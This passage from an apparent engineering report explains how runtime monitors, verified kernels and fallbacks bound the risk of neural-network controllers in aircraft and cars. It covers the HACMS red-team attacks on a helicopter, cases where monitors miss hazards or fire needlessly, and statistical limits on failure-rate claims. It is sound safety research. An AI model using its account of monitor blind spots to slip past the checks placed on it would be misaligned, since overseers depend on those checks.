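Several of these conditions are hard to meet with neural networks. A large network often runs on a graphics processor or similar accelerator, which typically accesses memory directly and sits in a computer with several processor cores. Klein and colleagues describe using a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. The safety case then depends on that unit and its configuration as well as on the kernel.

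According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The release notes *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describe one that could crash the system on some 32-bit Arm processors. It had been in every earlier version, and the proofs did not rule it out in verified configurations because they assumed that cache operations were correct. Exploiting it required more authority than the two main frameworks for building seL4 systems give to components. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues fixed in that release.

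### An attack on a helicopter in flight

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of isolation on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The main aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired a red team, professional security testers who play the part of attackers. At the start of the programme, the team compromised the original software within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). Klein and colleagues say the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

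The helicopter has a flight computer that controls its motion and a mission computer that handles the ground link and the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4 and put the camera software in its own partition, running ordinary Linux. The red team then had six weeks, the source code, and administrator access to that partition. They could run any program there, so they are a good stand-in for the arbitrary component in Wan and colleagues' theorem.

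*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team could not break out of the partition or disturb the vehicle's operation. When they attacked a smaller quadcopter from the same position in mid-flight, they destroyed its camera application, but everything it needed to fly kept working.

In February 2017, the helicopter was attacked in flight near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. One attack came through a compromised maintenance device in a USB socket. The other, simulating one planted by a supplier, started in the camera software and tried to reroute the helicopter into restricted airspace. Both attacks failed, and the pilot never touched the controls.

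This is good evidence that a verified kernel can contain hostile software on a real aircraft, but it comes from one red team, whose agreed rules excluded physical access and assumed correct hardware. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system without a formal proof, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. In its final report, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and said it had found no isolation failures in the verified components it assessed.

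The helicopter also did not need its camera to fly safely. Klein and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the camera partition can still send false data to the mission software, so the mission software has to validate that data. For a network that steers, the main hazard is a wrong command sent through the permitted channel, which no kernel can detect.

HACMS addressed part of this hazard in its last phase by adding a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter's geofencing code had its own correctness proof and that seL4 protected it from tampering. This was a small version of the complete stack, with a verified monitor on a verified kernel. Its guarantee covered the area's boundary but not how well the aircraft flew inside it.

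### What a new network can still change

If the stack meets all these conditions, installing a new network doesn't change the upper limit on the chance of a violation, but it may change the aircraft's performance. A worse network will produce more proposals outside the certified set, so the fallback will take over more often and more missions will fail. For example, an aircraft that stops every minute while taxiing can satisfy its safety case but be useless.

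Frequent stops can also undermine the safety case, as with the taxiing aircraft's overheated brakes. In the theorem, η has to hold for every possible component, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. If engineers calculated η for two stops per journey, their calculation doesn't cover a network that causes 20.

A new network may also take the vehicle into situations that rarely arose under the old one. Wan and colleagues warn that when some methods calibrate the estimated range of states on data from one controller in operation, the resulting guarantee does not automatically extend to another. For example, engineers might have measured the distance sensor's error while the old controller stayed 50 m from obstacles. If the new controller regularly closes to 23 m, the monitor will depend on readings at distances where nobody has checked the 2 m limit, and the limit could be false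 there even though the sensor and monitor are unchanged. If engineers designed the monitor around the old network's typical mistakes, it may also catch a smaller share of the new network's.

Some replacement networks also require changes to the surrounding stack, such as another camera, a faster accelerator or wider command limits. Engineers then have to revisit the isolation and recovery evidence that those changes affect.

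Replacing the network may invalidate other parts of the safety case even if the argument for the surrounding stack still holds. If the authority requires the network to meet level C, a retrained network needs new learning assurance. The network can be replaced without new evidence only if the authority accepts a safety case that requires no evidence about the network.

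## What can the monitor not check?

The taxiing monitor can reject a bad steering command because satellite navigation gives it the aircraft's position. But satellite navigation can't show whether there is a truck on the runway. Suppose an aircraft is about to land, and a neural network examining the camera images misses a truck and reports that the runway is clear. The monitor's rule is that the aircraft must go around (abandon the landing and climb away) if something is blocking the runway. If the monitor has only the network's report to go on, it will apply this rule correctly and still allow the landing.

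A safety margin doesn't solve the problem of missed obstacles. In the braking example, the margin covered errors that made the measured gap up to 2 m too long. A network that misses an obstacle may report the distance to whatever lies behind it, which could be 100 m too long.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier work on Simplex allowed for uncertain measurements of position and speed, but not for gross lapses in perception. The paper reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports existed. In three of them, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person. The paper cautions that these lapses did not necessarily cause the crashes.

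One remedy is a second source of information that involves no learning. But Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study camera-based landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks.

### When two situations look alike

A second source helps only if it can tell a blocked runway from a clear one. Wan and colleagues, who proved the theorem about certified sets of actions, also prove a limit on what any monitor can do when two situations look alike but require different decisions:

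risk + uselessness + distinguishability ≥ 1

In the landing example, the terms have these meanings:

- **Risk** is the monitor's limit on the chance that it certifies an unsafe action, such as landing, when a truck is on the runway.
- **Uselessness** is the chance that it forbids landing when the runway is clear. A monitor with a usefulness of 0.95 has a uselessness of 0.05.
- **Distinguishability** measures how differently the monitor's data behave in the two situations. It is the largest difference in probability that any yes-or-no test on the data could show. It is 0 if the data follow the same pattern in both situations and 1 if some test always separates them.

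Suppose the truck is dark grey, the light is poor, and distinguishability is only 0.1. The airline wants the monitor to permit at least 95% of landings on a clear runway. "The monitor permits landing" is a yes-or-no test on the data, so its probability can differ by at most 0.1 between a clear runway and one with the truck on it. To meet the airline's requirement, the monitor must therefore permit at least 85% of landings when the truck is there, which makes the risk at least 0.85 however good the monitor's software is.

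That 85% applies only to approaches where such a truck is present. If this happens once in ten million landings, the overall risk may be tolerable, but then the safety comes almost entirely from the airport's control of its vehicles rather than from the monitor.

Better sensors help by raising distinguishability. At the same usefulness, the lowest possible risk falls to 0.45 when distinguishability is 0.5, and to 0.05 when it is 0.9. When distinguishability is above 0.95, the theorem no longer rules out zero risk, but it doesn't guarantee that a monitor can achieve it.

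Repeated looks with the same sensor help more slowly. For one common model of sensor noise, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on distinguishability grows at most with the square root of the number of looks. If that limit is 0.1 for one look, the monitor needs at least 91 looks with independent noise before it can reach 0.95. If the truck exactly matches the tarmac in the camera's image, more looks don't help at all. An infrared camera might still detect the warm engine, so adding a different kind of sensor can help more than taking a hundred extra images.

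The designer can also avoid having to tell the two situations apart. One way is to limit the operating domain to airports that can guarantee no vehicle will be on the runway, which makes the airport responsible for proving it. Another is to permit only actions that are safe in both situations. For example, an aircraft can safely continue its descent as long as it can still go around, whether or not the truck is there. The images may become clearer on the way down. If no such action remains, the monitor has to engage the fallback.

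### Guards that need learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also want the neural network guarded by a simpler component that engineers can assure. But many guards must also perceive the world, and may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems with assured guards from those whose guards nobody can fully assure.

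*Models are Central to AI Assurance* attributes the difficulty to the system's internal model of its surroundings. A guard in a self-driving car might calculate stopping distances perfectly, but it would usually calculate them from a model built by learned perception. According to the paper, nobody can assure that model's accuracy.

One proposed remedy is diversity, meaning that the guard perceives the world differently from the network it guards. Suppose two networks each miss one truck in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same truck once in a million cases. If the second network misses a tenth of the trucks that the first one misses, both will miss the same truck once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Two networks that learned from similar images will probably make errors in the same dim light and shadows. A camera and a radar are a better pair because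 they have less in common.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls for research on AI-based checkers that are both diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The difficulty is demonstrating that reliability. If engineers had a way to show that a learned checker was reliable enough, they could try it on the original network and might not need the checker. A learned checker makes most sense when its job is much easier than the network's, such as deciding whether anything at all is on the runway.

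They also recommend defence in depth, so that no single failure can cause an accident. At an airport, a controller clears the aircraft to land, a ground radar may track traffic on the runway, and the pilots look out of the window. A camera-based guard matters only when the other layers have failed. But the layers can fail together. For example, fog can block the view of the camera, the pilots and a controller who relies on looking out of the tower.

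Another proposal is to divide the operating domain (the industry term is "operational design domain", or ODD) into very small pieces called micro-ODDs. For example, a guard for night landings on one runway could compare each image with stored images of that runway when empty. This works well if a clock and a position sensor can determine which piece applies. If the pieces depend on whether the tarmac is wet or in shadow, the system needs more perception to choose the right guard.

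All these measures reduce dependence on a single learned part. But the induction proof needs a proven maximum error, like the 2 m in the braking example, and none of them provides one if the guard still relies on learned perception.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to monitor the network's inputs and switch to the fallback when the network is likely to be wrong. Dario and colleagues sort these monitors into three types.

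An operating-domain monitor checks stated conditions, such as visibility or distance from the runway. It can often use ordinary sensors and rules, but it can't detect when the network fails in conditions where it should work. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to predict directly whether this network will get a given input wrong.

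Out-of-distribution monitors, though widely researched, detect unfamiliar inputs, and unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. Dario and colleagues cite work showing that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Most of the detectors they review were designed for networks that label a whole image. Few were designed for networks that locate objects within it, which is harder and is what a network processing runway camera images has to do. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found that engineers elsewhere also rely on an indirect measure. The right answer is often unavailable during operation, so they estimate how well the model is doing from shifts in the data.

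Many of the detectors are themselves learned components. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and reconstruct its training images. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large error can trigger an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the detector as a separate model that may need to be retrained along with the main network and may require revisions to the safety case. Using such a monitor loses much of the advantage of a safety argument that stays valid when the network changes, because what counts as unfamiliar depends on the old network's training data.

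*RAPT* (2026), which tests a new anomaly detector for humanoid robots in simulation, shows how much such detectors can miss. With the alarm threshold set so that only 0.5% of normal runs cause a false alarm, the new detector caught 34 percentage points more of the anomalies than its strongest rival, so the rival must have missed at least 34% of them. One version of the new detector missed 28%.

Several rival detectors had reasonable scores on AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates normal from abnormal cases across all thresholds. But they did badly when false alarms had to be rare, because the most unusual normal cases looked much like the mildest abnormal ones. A monitor's miss rate at the false-alarm rate the operator can accept is therefore a better basis for choosing it than its average performance.

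These figures come from simulated robots, so they don't predict how a runway detector would perform, but they give a sense of scale. At an airport with 200 landings a day, a 0.5% false-alarm rate would cause about one needless go-around every day. Catching 72% of the network's errors would reduce undetected errors by less than a factor of four. Engineers could lower the alarm threshold to catch more errors, but that would cause more needless go-arounds.

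### An obstacle detector that engineers can verify

In Perception Simplex, the network identifies cars, cyclists and pedestrians and predicts where they are going. The monitor's task is easier because it only has to detect whether something solid is in the way.

Bansal and colleagues justify this simplification mathematically. To avoid all obstacles, a vehicle needs to know the total area they occupy, but not where one ends and the next begins or what each one is. Height matters only for deciding whether the vehicle can pass underneath. A detector that doesn't classify objects can't repeat the failure in the pedestrian crash, where the software lost track of the danger when its classification of the pedestrian changed.

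The monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional geometric algorithm separates the points on the ground from those on obstacles and groups the obstacle points together. It took 40 milliseconds on a single processor core to handle a scan of about 170,000 points. Because engineers can analyse every step, they can work out which obstacles it must detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

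y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The guarantee holds only under stated constraints, but within them it replaces a measured success rate with a definite limit.

That limit determines a safe speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that k is 0.01 and b is 5 cm. The monitor is certain to detect a 50 cm obstacle from 45 m away, and a 20 cm obstacle from 15 m. With the acceleration, braking and cycle time from the braking example, and no distance error, the vehicle may travel at up to 22.4 m/s (81 km/h) if every obstacle is at least 50 cm high. If some are only 20 cm high, the limit is 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The guarantee does not cover a 4 cm obstacle at any speed.

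Perception Simplex solves the perception problem for one hazard. It assumes that obstacles are stationary, though it also covers those moving away from the vehicle. It can't recognize a red light, and its guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

The monitor also treats everything in its field of view as critical, and its only response is to stop the vehicle. A car parked safely in the next lane can therefore trigger a stop.

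### What the monitor may borrow from the network

The network usually identifies the parked car's lane correctly, but the normal rule in safety engineering is that a monitor must ignore such unproven information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for relaxing that rule. It represents the driving software as a diagram in which an arrow from one function to another means that errors in the first can spread to the second. A function's position in the diagram relative to the network's obstacle detector determines whether the monitor may use that function's output.

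- If no path of arrows connects the two in either direction, the monitor may use the output. Lane detection is their example.
- If the function feeds the obstacle detector, as a program that prepares the sensor data might, the monitor may not use it. An error there could hide an obstacle from both the network and the monitor.
- If the function depends on the obstacle detector, as route planning does, they exclude it too. The link would create a loop, which their analysis doesn't cover.

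With lane information, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The vehicle provably remains protected when the obstacle detector is the only part of the network to fail.

The proof doesn't cover the case where lane detection also fails. The paper argues that this gap matters little, because a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous, just as a car without brakes is. But the older monitor would have prevented some of the resulting crashes. If the lane detector wrongly places a parked truck in the next lane, the older monitor still stops the car, while the new one only releases the throttle.

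The paper's formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose both detectors have failed, and the lane error has a 10% chance of causing an accident by itself and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, while the missed obstacle has a 90% chance of causing an accident if nothing intervenes. The chance of an accident is then 91% without a monitor, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 51% with Synergistic Simplex. The inputs are invented, but the results show that the added risk, which the paper calls "marginal", isn't always so.

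The lane detector and the obstacle detector could also plausibly fail at the same time, for example because of glare. The conditions bar each detector from using the other's output, but allow both to use the output of a third function. In the experiments, both detectors' outputs came from the same end-to-end driving model, using the same camera and lidar data.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of software and obstacle position. They simulated the network missing a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from a run on an empty road.

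| Driving software | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The obstacle near the lane did not require braking, and even the unprotected network passed it safely every time. Perception Simplex therefore stopped unnecessarily in the nine journeys it failed to complete, and adding lane information let it complete six of them. The test ended a run as soon as the vehicle came to a full stop, so even a brief halt counted as a failed journey.

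The tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and they assumed working sensors and correct lane detection. They show that the monitor behaves as designed when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold on a real road.

When the monitor rejects a plan, it can also send the obstacle's location to the planning software, which can then try again. Retries were dangerous with a monitor that made random errors, but they are safe here as long as the check never accepts an unsafe action. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs.

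### Rules that nobody can write

Perception Simplex works because engineers can define "nothing solid within stopping distance" in terms of heights and distances. Many tasks people give to neural networks have no such definition.

A monitor cannot reliably check a rule that depends on a judgment people disagree about. For example, a considerate driver slows down for a pedestrian who is about to cross, but no sensor measures "about to cross", and two people watching the same video may disagree about whether the pedestrian is. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that when people label the same image differently, some error will remain however good the training is. The monitor has the same problem because there is no agreed answer to check against.

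Engineers can replace the intended rule with one the monitor can check, such as "slow down if anyone is within a metre of the kerb". The monitor can enforce that rule, but the car will slow for everyone waiting at a bus stop, and it won't slow for a child running towards the road from a garden until the child is that close. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty in much of the office work people give to language models, where correctness is hard to specify or check.

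A monitor can also miss a hazard that engineers could easily have described but didn't think of. The lidar monitor checks for things that stick up from the road, so its guarantee doesn't cover an open manhole. The car could drive into one with every sensor working and every rule satisfied. Bensalem and colleagues note that traditional safety standards concentrate on malfunctions, while a newer automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from performance limits or an incomplete specification.

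Engineers can't find a missing safety requirement in the monitor's records, because every check will have passed. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend modelling cause and effect in the system and its surroundings, so that engineers can argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete. They claim only that this and their other proposals may partly close the gaps.

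### When no fallback is safe

A monitor that detects danger also needs a safe response to trigger. A landing aircraft can usually go around, so a monitor that cannot determine whether the runway is clear can treat it as blocked. Each false alarm then wastes time and fuel, but the aircraft stays safe.

Going around is a safe fallback only while the aircraft has enough fuel. Suppose the monitor has triggered two needless go-arounds, leaving enough fuel for only one more approach. Going around again is now unsafe, and landing is safe only if the runway is clear.

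Both remaining options are risky. Which one is better depends on how likely it is that something is on the runway, and the best available estimate of that may come from the neural network.

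## How low a failure rate can be claimed for the whole system?

A neural network lacks most of the evidence that software development usually produces, but engineers can run it and count its failures. If they could run it long enough to show that it meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, they might not need the other evidence.

### How far testing can go

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 1% chance of completing it:

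T = −ln(0.01)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 525,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 525 years. A single failure during that time would raise the total to 6.6 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also ruled out the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They applied this method to published data on six programs, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to meet that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

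Progress slows because frequent bugs show up first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also calculate that, for someone with no prior opinion of the system, a billion hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another billion.

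Testing is much more practical for a less demanding target. To show that a component fails less than once in 10⁵ hours, testers need about 460,000 failure-free hours, which 100 vehicles running continuously could complete in a little over six months. The mix of situations must match real operation, and someone has to recognise every dangerous output, including those a monitor would have caught. All the hours must come from the same version of the network, because retraining can introduce new failures.

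*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a faster method. It makes small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer after each change. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often such changes would cause an error. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values. The method measures sensitivity to small changes in known inputs, not failures per hour in service. Its estimates of very rare errors also depend on the scores following the bell curve, which they do not always do.

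Testing can therefore support a claimed failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the target rate. A monitor that missed only one in 10,000 dangerous failures would seem to make up the difference.

### Why multiplying the failure rates gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the component's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour by the monitor's miss rate of 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is the accident rate only if the monitor is no more likely to miss a dangerous situation when the component fails than at any other time. Suppose nearly all the component's failures happen in low sun. If the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 10,000 overall but one in 100 in low sun, the accident rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the calculated figure.

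Statisticians describe this in terms of difficulty. Each situation has some probability of defeating the component, θ_A, and some probability of defeating the monitor, θ_B. For a situation chosen at random from those that occur in operation:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if situations that are hard for the component tend to be hard for the monitor too. It may be positive even if separate teams develop the two without communicating, because fog, for example, is hard for both.

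In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that these separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

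Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

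Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed in 323 of the million cases. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed in all 323 of those cases, though it failed in only 936 overall. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

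The mistakes were ones that several people working separately can easily make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The experiment used short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that a system with several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that the extra versions were useless. According to Butler and Finelli, later experiments confirmed the finding.

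Cost used to discourage N-version programming. Language models can now write the extra versions cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this, but the versions can still share mistakes.

A monitor has a different job from the component it checks, so their failures may overlap less than those of two versions of one program, but this is hard to prove. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually failed together once in 10⁷ hours, 100 years of testing would still probably show no shared failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

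### A monitor that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way round this for a monitor simple enough that it might have no critical flaws. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for a plausible claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might be able to make that claim. Regulators would not accept the claim as certain, but they might accept a probability that it was true.

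A perfect monitor here is one that will never fail critically, however long it operates. Let f be the component's rate of dangerous failures per hour and q the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument concerns a very short period of operation.

1. An accident requires the component to fail and the monitor to miss the failure.
2. Only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure. The chance of an accident is therefore no greater than the chance that the component fails during this period and the monitor is imperfect.
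3. Imperfection is a permanent property of the monitor and does not vary from one moment to the next. If f is known, learning that the monitor is imperfect says nothing about whether the component will fail in this particular period.
4. The two probabilities in step 2 can therefore be multiplied. Dividing by the length of the period gives a rate.

accident rate ≤ f × q

With f = 10⁻⁵ per hour and q = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The third step makes the multiplication valid. Whether the component fails and whether the monitor misses the failure both depend on conditions such as low sun, but whether the monitor has a flaw somewhere is the same in all conditions.

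The argument is also conservative, because it assumes that any imperfect monitor misses every failure, even if the monitor's only flaw would appear once in a trillion hours. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, has since extended the approach to systems that are only "quasi-perfect".

Detection alone does not prevent an accident, because the system must also switch to a working fallback. For the bound to cover the complete stack, the claim of perfection must include the switch and fallback, or engineers must add the failure rates of those two parts separately. Random hardware faults also need their own calculation.

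This method, unlike the induction proof for runtime assurance, requires a component that is already very reliable. Even the best generally retrained version of TaxiNet left the runway about 0.7 times per hour in testing, so it would need a q of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ to meet the target. Each new network also needs 460,000 hours of testing, which Wan and colleagues' theorem does not require.

### Randomness and doubt

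The figure of 10⁻⁹ is an average over two possibilities. The monitor may be perfect and never miss a failure, or it may be imperfect, in which case the accident rate could be as high as 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million flight hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of accidents is 0.01. But every aircraft has the same monitor, so the risk is concentrated. There is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the fleet has no accidents of this kind, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bound allows up to 100 of them. An authority would presumably ground the fleet after the first few.

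Littlewood and Rushby separate randomness in the world from doubt about it. Chance partly determines whether the component will meet a situation in the next hour that makes it fail. They also treat the monitor's imperfection as a matter of chance, by imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced. If one in 10,000 of those programs would be flawed, q is 10⁻⁴. This randomness would remain even if assessors knew f and q exactly.

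Assessors do not know either value, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose they are unsure whether the engineers understood the hazards. If the engineers did, the assessors would put f at 10⁻⁶ and q at 10⁻⁵. If not, they would put f at 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and q at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. They consider the two cases equally likely, so f and q still average 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. But the average of f × q is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, nearly twice the product of the averages.

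Littlewood and Rushby argue that links between the two parts' failures come from causes that affect both, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. For two shutdown systems like those at Sizewell, they add a term, C, for common causes. Their example uses a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the main system, a 10⁻² chance that the backup is imperfect, and 10⁻⁵ for C. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Half of that comes from C, so improving either system could not bring the total below 10⁻⁵.

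For a monitor, they replace C with M, the rate of dangerous failures from mechanisms that the component and monitor share:

accident rate ≤ M + f × q

They believe good design can make M very small, but the claim holds only if M is much smaller than 10⁻⁹. If the network and the monitor both used a satellite receiver that gave a dangerously wrong position once in 10⁷ hours, the lowest failure rate we could claim for the system would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, however good the monitor's software was.

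The test result also doesn't provide the average estimate of f that the formula requires from assessors. After 460,000 failure-free hours, they can be 99% confident that f is below 10⁻⁵, but the remaining 1% could include much higher values. Littlewood and Rushby describe a later method for handling this, summed up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 99% confident that f is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 94% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁹. The method doesn't convert this confidence into a single accident rate.

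### The cost of needless interventions

A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. The component's reliability gives no protection here, because the monitor can do this by itself at any time. Littlewood and Rushby limit the rate with a similar formula:

needless intervention rate ≤ M₂ + r × q₂

M₂ covers shared mechanisms, q₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that makes it intervene needlessly, and r is how often it would do so if it had one. Testers can show that r is below 10⁻³ per hour with about 4,600 hours of operation without a needless intervention. If q₂ is 10⁻⁴ and M₂ is negligible, the limit on the rate of needless interventions is 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is easily low enough if a needless intervention only stops the aircraft on a taxiway, but a hundred times too high if it could be catastrophic.

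To compare designs, Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the severity of its worst consequences and add the results. A monitor is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it introduces. The formula counts only interventions that violate the monitor's rule. If the rule requires stopping for a car parked in the next lane, a perfect monitor will stop every time, and the formula will count none of those stops.

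A monitor can meet its specification and still cause a dangerous failure. In 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor checking the data on one of the aircraft's electronic links treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a fault, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. As its specification required, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

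Guarding against false alarms can also suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks had plenty of fuel. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel monitor, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. A faulty main computer was still counted as working, so the crew never received the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have chosen this rule to prevent false alarms, since the main computers could measure the fuel level more accurately.

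### What could justify one in 10,000?

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, so the worked example uses the most favourable end of their range. They also admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The evidence they envisage includes a very simple design, a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without any failures. If the final tests or the proof reveal even one fault, the engineers can no longer claim that the monitor is perfect and must replace it entirely.

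A good record with earlier monitors helps little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and there was no prior reason to trust or distrust it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. To reach 1 in 10,000 from the record alone, engineers would need 9,998 earlier monitors made in the same way, and would need to know that all of them were perfect.

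Proof therefore has to provide most of the confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none where they already did. The seL4 microkernel is encouraging, since nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. But seL4 is one piece of software, and a defect in how it managed cache memory escaped the proofs because they assumed cache operations were correct.

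A proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the monitor is perfect only if it never misses a critical failure. So q must include any chance that the specification is wrong or incomplete. The braking monitor that made no allowance for wet roads could have a valid proof and still be imperfect. If assessors think there is a 1% chance that the engineers overlooked a hazard of this kind, q is at least 0.01. With the same component, the limit on the accident rate then rises from 10⁻⁹ to at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if there is no chance of a programming error.

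Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case for the whole system rather than from the software's detailed requirements, which may contain the mistake that the monitor needs to catch. On the A340, for example, a monitor that checked whether fuel was properly distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm earlier, whatever the fuel computers reported about their own health.

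Even a well-chosen rule can be a poor indicator of the hazard in some situations. Littlewood and Rushby say that perfection is the wrong concept here, because a rule's accuracy varies from case to case. If the rule is least accurate in the same low sun that causes the component to make errors, shared difficulty is again a problem.

For the same reason, the argument does not apply to a monitor that relies on learned perception. Bensalem and colleagues think a learned model is unlikely to be perfect, or even possibly perfect, for any real-world task because its failures are too easy to find. The lidar monitor in Perception Simplex is a better candidate, but only for the obstacles and conditions that its detection guarantee covers.

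### When a better network makes the vehicle less safe

Improving the component does not always make the whole system safer. In simulated driving, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found that further training could make the controller safer by itself but the vehicle less safe, because the failures that remained were ones the monitor missed.

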